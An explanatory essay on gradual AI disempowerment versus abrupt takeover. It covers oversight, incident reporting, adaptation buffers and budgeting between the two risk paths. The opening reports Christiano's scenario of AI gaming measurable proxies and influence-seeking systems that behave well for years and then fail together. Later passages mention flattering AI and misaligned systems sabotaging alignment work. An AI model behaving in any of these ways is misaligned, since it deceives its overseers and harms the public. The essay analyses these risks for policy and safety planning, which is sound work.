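The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had earlier described a similar problem with measurement in *What failure looks like* (2019). Training works better on goals that people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, than on what they actually want, such as less crime. An AI system working for the police could lower reported crime by discouraging complaints. For a while, people would correct such failures by choosing better measures, but eventually the systems would become too complicated for them to do this. Many people would be getting richer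 in the meantime, so there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

Christiano also describes how this could end abruptly. Training rewards AI that performs well, and an AI that sought influence would perform well to get it. Such systems could behave well for years and then stop doing so during a war or a natural disaster, when people could not recover from many of them failing at once. Fixing small failures promptly could hide the danger, because people might never see a medium-sized failure that alarmed them into acting.

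*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, caused abruptly by a very powerful system, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. In the paper's fictional 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. Society might manage any one of these harms alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with. The scenario illustrates this mechanism but does not estimate how likely it is to occur.

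An invented example shows the role of resilience, which is society's ability to absorb and recover from harm done with or by AI. Give society a strength score out of 100. Each year, AI-related harms remove *d* points, and society repairs a share *r* of the gap between its current score and 100. The score settles at:

100 − d/r

If the harm *d* is 5 and the repair rate *r* is 25%, the score settles at 80. Doubling the harm or halving the repair rate lowers it to 60. Doing both lowers it to 20, at which point a 30-point crisis would cause society to collapse. In this example, repairing damage twice as fast is as useful as halving the harm.

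Jedlička objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, when people would also strike, campaign, boycott products and vote for restrictions. This is a fair criticism of the scenarios as forecasts. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that these forms of pressure weaken as institutions need people less, so opposition would have to come early to be effective.

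### Would people see it coming and stop it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a detailed case against the argument, starting with ownership. People who own shares, land or companies would still have an income after human wages disappeared. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. The essay accepts that wealth would become extremely concentrated, since few people own much capital, but argues that this is no reason to expect everyone to lose control.

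Owners could still lose control if careful ones grow more slowly than reckless ones. Suppose that owners who review their AI's important decisions start with 90% of all capital and earn 5% a year. The rest let AI pursue growth without restriction, and their capital grows by 20% a year. After 20 years, the careful owners have only 38% of the total. The remainder still legally belongs to people, but nobody is really directing it. If the reckless owners earn 6% instead of 20%, the careful ones keep 88%. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how much human oversight slows growth, and the essay reasonably criticizes the paper for not showing that competitive pressure would be strong enough.

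Another objection is that well-aligned AI would warn people that they were about to lose power. The essay argues that only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and that they would get this warning from truthful, superintelligent assistants. These leaders would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

The essay's best reply is that people may not want truthful AI. It describes a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models for particular customers. Most customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify using it. Some companies still sell truthful AI, but most people dismiss its warnings as attacks on their status.

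People could also use AI to defend their interests, for example through a personal AI representative that negotiates, votes or goes to court for them. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a reply by one of the paper's authors, argues that this would help only a little, because companies and states would have representatives too and could afford far more computing power for them. A person who sues a large company today faces human lawyers and can sometimes outsmart them. A cheap AI model would have much less chance against the best model running with far more computing power. A company's AI systems could also coordinate more easily than millions of personal ones with different aims.

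In a comment on the reply, one reader proposes that governments run the system and give every citizen an equally powerful representative. This would remove the gap between rich and poor citizens, but it would depend on the state staying on its citizens' side. The reply concludes that people need a state that works to empower its citizens, and that no technology can provide one.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people can wait to address a gradual problem, because they will understand it better once it begins and may have powerful AI to help solve it, whereas an AI takeover could leave no chance to respond. This is a good reason to put urgent research on takeovers first, but not to delay work on laws and institutions, which take a long time to build. The United States, for example, did not set federal safety standards for cars until 1966. People may also find it harder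 to change the rules once they have less influence.

Total disempowerment despite solved alignment is, by the essay's guess, about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Its objections are strong against the claim that everyone would lose power but much weaker against the claim that most people would. The essay also accepts that economic, political and cultural changes could concentrate power without anyone deliberately seizing it.

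### Oversight where people use AI

Hospitals, banks, companies and government offices decide what their AI systems may do, so they would carry out much of the oversight. Each organisation would need to know which systems it uses, what those systems can change and who can switch them off. It would also need staff who can still do the work without AI. The EU's AI Act includes some duties of this kind. For example, organisations that use AI for high-risk purposes such as hiring must assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

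Regulators of aviation, medicine and banking already know what a serious failure looks like in their own field, and they can inspect firms or withdraw licences. California's DMV, for example, could bar Waymo from freeways within days because it already licensed the cars. But a hospital and a bank may use the same AI model, and if it failed in both places, neither regulator would see the whole pattern, so someone has to combine their information.

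Incident reporting can reveal problems that no single organisation would notice. Suppose an AI system makes a dangerous mistake once in every 100,000 uses. A hospital that uses it 10,000 times a year would see one mistake a decade, but 500 hospitals sharing their reports would see 50 a year. A good model is the confidential system that NASA has run since 1976, where American pilots report near misses and, in return, often avoid penalties for honest mistakes.

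Liability gives organisations a reason to be careful even when no regulator is watching. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Liability works well for a clear loss to an identifiable person, but badly when a million people each lose a little or when the damage is more than a company could pay.

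Gradual disempowerment makes it especially important to decide who may delegate which decisions to AI. A shop can let AI reorder stock because mistakes cost little and are easy to undo. Decisions to imprison someone, cut off benefits or use a weapon need much stricter limits. European data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

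That ruling matters because a person can approve an AI's decisions without really making them. An official who has to approve 200 cases in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. An auditor could check how long officials spend on a case, how often they overrule the AI and whether their employer penalises them for overruling it.

Some work on resilience doesn't depend on controlling AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes measures that change what AI can do from measures that help society cope with it, and argues that both are necessary. For example, a hospital can keep paper procedures in case of a cyberattack, and a health ministry can monitor for new diseases, whatever their cause. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad portfolio of defences in which alignment is only one part, and call resilience the most neglected component. They expect highly capable models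 to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on every model behaving well.

### Aligning many systems inside institutions

Alignment research usually asks whether one model does what its developer or user wants. In a gradual transition, the concern is the combined effect of many AI systems working for different organisations. Even if every system followed its instructions, the result could be bad for people. For example, if each landlord's AI set rents as the landlord wished, tenants could be left with nowhere affordable to live.

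Researchers would therefore have to test institutions as well as models. A realistic test of a hospital's AI would include the doctors who use it, the managers who judge those doctors by how many patients they see, and the insurer's AI that decides which treatments to pay for. The test would also have to last long enough to show whether doctors gradually stopped questioning the hospital AI's advice.

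Copies of one model can also miss the same errors when they are used as separate checks. Suppose a bank uses three AI systems to check for serious errors, and each misses 10% of them. If the systems fail independently, only 0.1% of errors get past all three, but if they are copies of one model and miss the same errors, 10% get through. Buying models from different developers would help, but less so if the developers trained them on similar data.

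Researchers also know little about how AI systems of unequal ability bargain with each other. *Individual AI representatives* reports that its author's research group tried to study this experimentally but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. Such experiments would be directly useful to anyone who hopes personal AI representatives will protect people.

Better alignment of individual models would still help. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the scenario it disputes requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for years, even though millions of AI systems could be working on alignment. Those systems might solve the problem, or they might be misaligned enough to sabotage the work. Slight misalignment could still persist if nobody wanted to pay for the solution, or if companies aligned AI with their own interests rather than the public's.

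### How long society has to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare. Cybersecurity agencies could help power companies improve their defences, and health agencies could stockpile protective equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

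Toner distinguishes between policies that target the most advanced models and policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. The most advanced models need enormous computing power, so governments can hope to track who trains them, but a fixed capability becomes cheaper every year. Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that even real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and that they were enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

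The fall in AI prices gives a rough idea of the length of the buffer. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. If it falls *k*-fold a year, the number of years it takes to go from *C*₀ to *C*₁ is:

ln(C₀/C₁)/ln(k)

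With *k* = 13, a task that costs $100 costs $1 after about 22 months. Other estimates of *k* give quite different times. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (*AI智力进入大降价时代*, 2026), citing the research behind Roodman and Bye's article, reports that prices fall about 75-fold a year when a capability is new, and more slowly after two years.

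| Yearly fall in price | Time from $100 to $1 | Time from $100,000 to $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 34 months | 52 months |
| 10-fold | 24 months | 36 months |
| 13-fold | 22 months | 32 months |
| 75-fold | 13 months | 19 months |

The fastest rate of price decline may be the most relevant, because people have had the least time to prepare for new capabilities. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for about 0.04 cents, so the price fell roughly 80-fold a year.

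A lower price doesn't always mean criminals can use the capability. A company can sell a cheap model and still refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. Benchmarks also measure real attacks poorly, and developers may tune models to do well on them. The table shows how quickly the buffer could shrink, but it doesn't predict when any particular attack will become possible.

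Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer: forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and delaying their spread for a limited time. If experts see a capability coming six months in advance, its price takes 22 months to fall to a level criminals can afford, and developers delay open versions by another six months, defenders have 34 months. A water company could train its staff and update its software in that time, but it might not be able to replace control equipment bought to last 20 years.

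Threats could also arrive faster than people can deal with them. If a new dangerous capability appeared every six months and each took 24 months to prepare for, governments would have to run four programmes at once. Toner admits that the strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly, and does not propose it as protection against AI systems that try to take control. Slowing the development of new models would help in a gradual transition as well as in a single event, because it would leave more time between threats.

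### Which measures help on both paths?

The ratings in the next table are judgements based on the arguments for each account, because nobody has measured how well these policies work on either path.

| Measure | If there is an event | If the transition is gradual | Useful on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before developers use them internally | High value | Some value, because it can find flaws before customers are exposed | Yes |
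| Protecting model weights | High value | Some value, because it lengthens the adaptation buffer | Yes |
| Waiting periods and limits on computing power for AI research | High value if the delay is long enough | Some value when defenders need more time | Partly |
| Outside audits, published safety evidence and protection for whistleblowers | High value | High value | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Some value, mainly for near misses inside AI companies | High value | Yes |
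| Technical staff in government | High value | High value | Yes |
| Sector rules and liability | Low value, because they mostly act after deployment | High value | No |
| Limits on what people may delegate to AI | Some value, because AI controls fewer critical systems | High value | Yes |
| Defences against cyberattacks and pandemics | Some value, because they block some routes to a takeover | High value | Yes |
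| Wider ownership and income that doesn't depend on jobs | Low value beforehand, high value afterwards if people keep control | High value | Partly |

Most of the measures help on both paths, but they can compete for money and expert staff. A specialist who spends a week testing unreleased models for a government can't spend that week investigating a hospital's AI. Whether a measure helps on both paths can also depend on its details. An incident-reporting law that covered only products on sale, for example, would miss the events inside AI companies that most worry supporters of the event account.

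### Dividing a limited budget

Suppose a government has to divide a budget between two kinds of work. The percentages below are invented and show the share of expected losses each kind would avert if it received the whole budget.

| | Event path | Gradual path |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold work, such as testing and securing leading models | 4% | 1% |
| Transition work, such as sector rules and resilience | 1% | 3% |

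Let *p* be the probability of an event. Threshold work averts an average of 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and transition work averts an average of *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*. These are equal when *p* is 40%, so the government should prefer threshold work above that probability and transition work below it.

This assumes that both paths lead to equal losses. If losses on the event path were twice as large, the break-even probability would fall to 25%. So people who think an event is unlikely can still have good reason to prioritise preparing for it, if they expect it to be much worse than a bad gradual transition.

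The calculation also recommends spending everything on one kind of work, which is rarely sensible. The first million dollars can pay for the most useful tests or close the most obvious gaps in a hospital's security, and later spending usually achieves less. Suppose instead that benefits rise with the square root of spending, so that four times the money brings twice the benefit. The best share for threshold work is then:

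(1 + 3p)²/((1 + 3p)² + (3 − 2p)²)

| Probability of an event | Best share for threshold work, constant returns | Best share for threshold work, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 18% |
| 20% | 0% | 27% |
| 40% | Any share | 50% |
| 60% | 100% | 71% |
| 80% | 100% | 86% |

With diminishing returns, someone who gives an event a 20% chance and someone who gives it 60% would each fund both kinds of work, but in different proportions. A very small grant could still reasonably go to one project, especially if that kind of work needs a minimum amount of money to be useful.

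The research organisation RAND developed a method called robust decision making for choices where people can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts look for a strategy that works reasonably well in many possible futures instead of the best one for a single forecast. In the example with diminishing returns, an even split is such a strategy, averting 3.5% of losses on the event path and 2.8% on the gradual one. A government that knew the path in advance could avert only slightly more, 4.1% on the event path or 3.2% on the gradual one.

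### What people on both sides already agree on

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a list of points on which people from both camps agree. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which automated AI research leads rapidly to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write it, worked on the list with Narayanan and Kapoor. At a workshop, they had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised not to find any.

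Both groups agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, auditors to examine models during training as well as at the end, and the law to protect whistleblowers and independent researchers. They also want governments to hire more technical experts and to watch for companies making rapid AI progress in secret.

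They agree that wider use of AI is generally good, partly because defenders can use it against cyberattacks and people learn about its faults by using it. But wider use could also lead to gradual disempowerment. Limits on delegation would reduce this conflict. For example, a hospital can use AI widely while doctors keep the final decision on treatment.

Some of the shared forecasts now look wrong. Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's mathematical results from October 2026. The policies don't depend on this forecast, and faster progress makes most of them more urgent.

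The groups still disagree about what will keep advanced AI under control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of that control to come from safeguards outside the model. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree for weaker AI, but they expect those safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider alignment much more important. This affects how much each group would spend on alignment, even where both support the same laws.

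They are also working together on measurements that could show early which future is more likely. A government could use these measurements to revise its budget as evidence arrives. If the results raised its estimate of the probability of an event from 20% to 60%, the best share of the budget for threshold work would rise from 27% to 71% in the example with diminishing returns.
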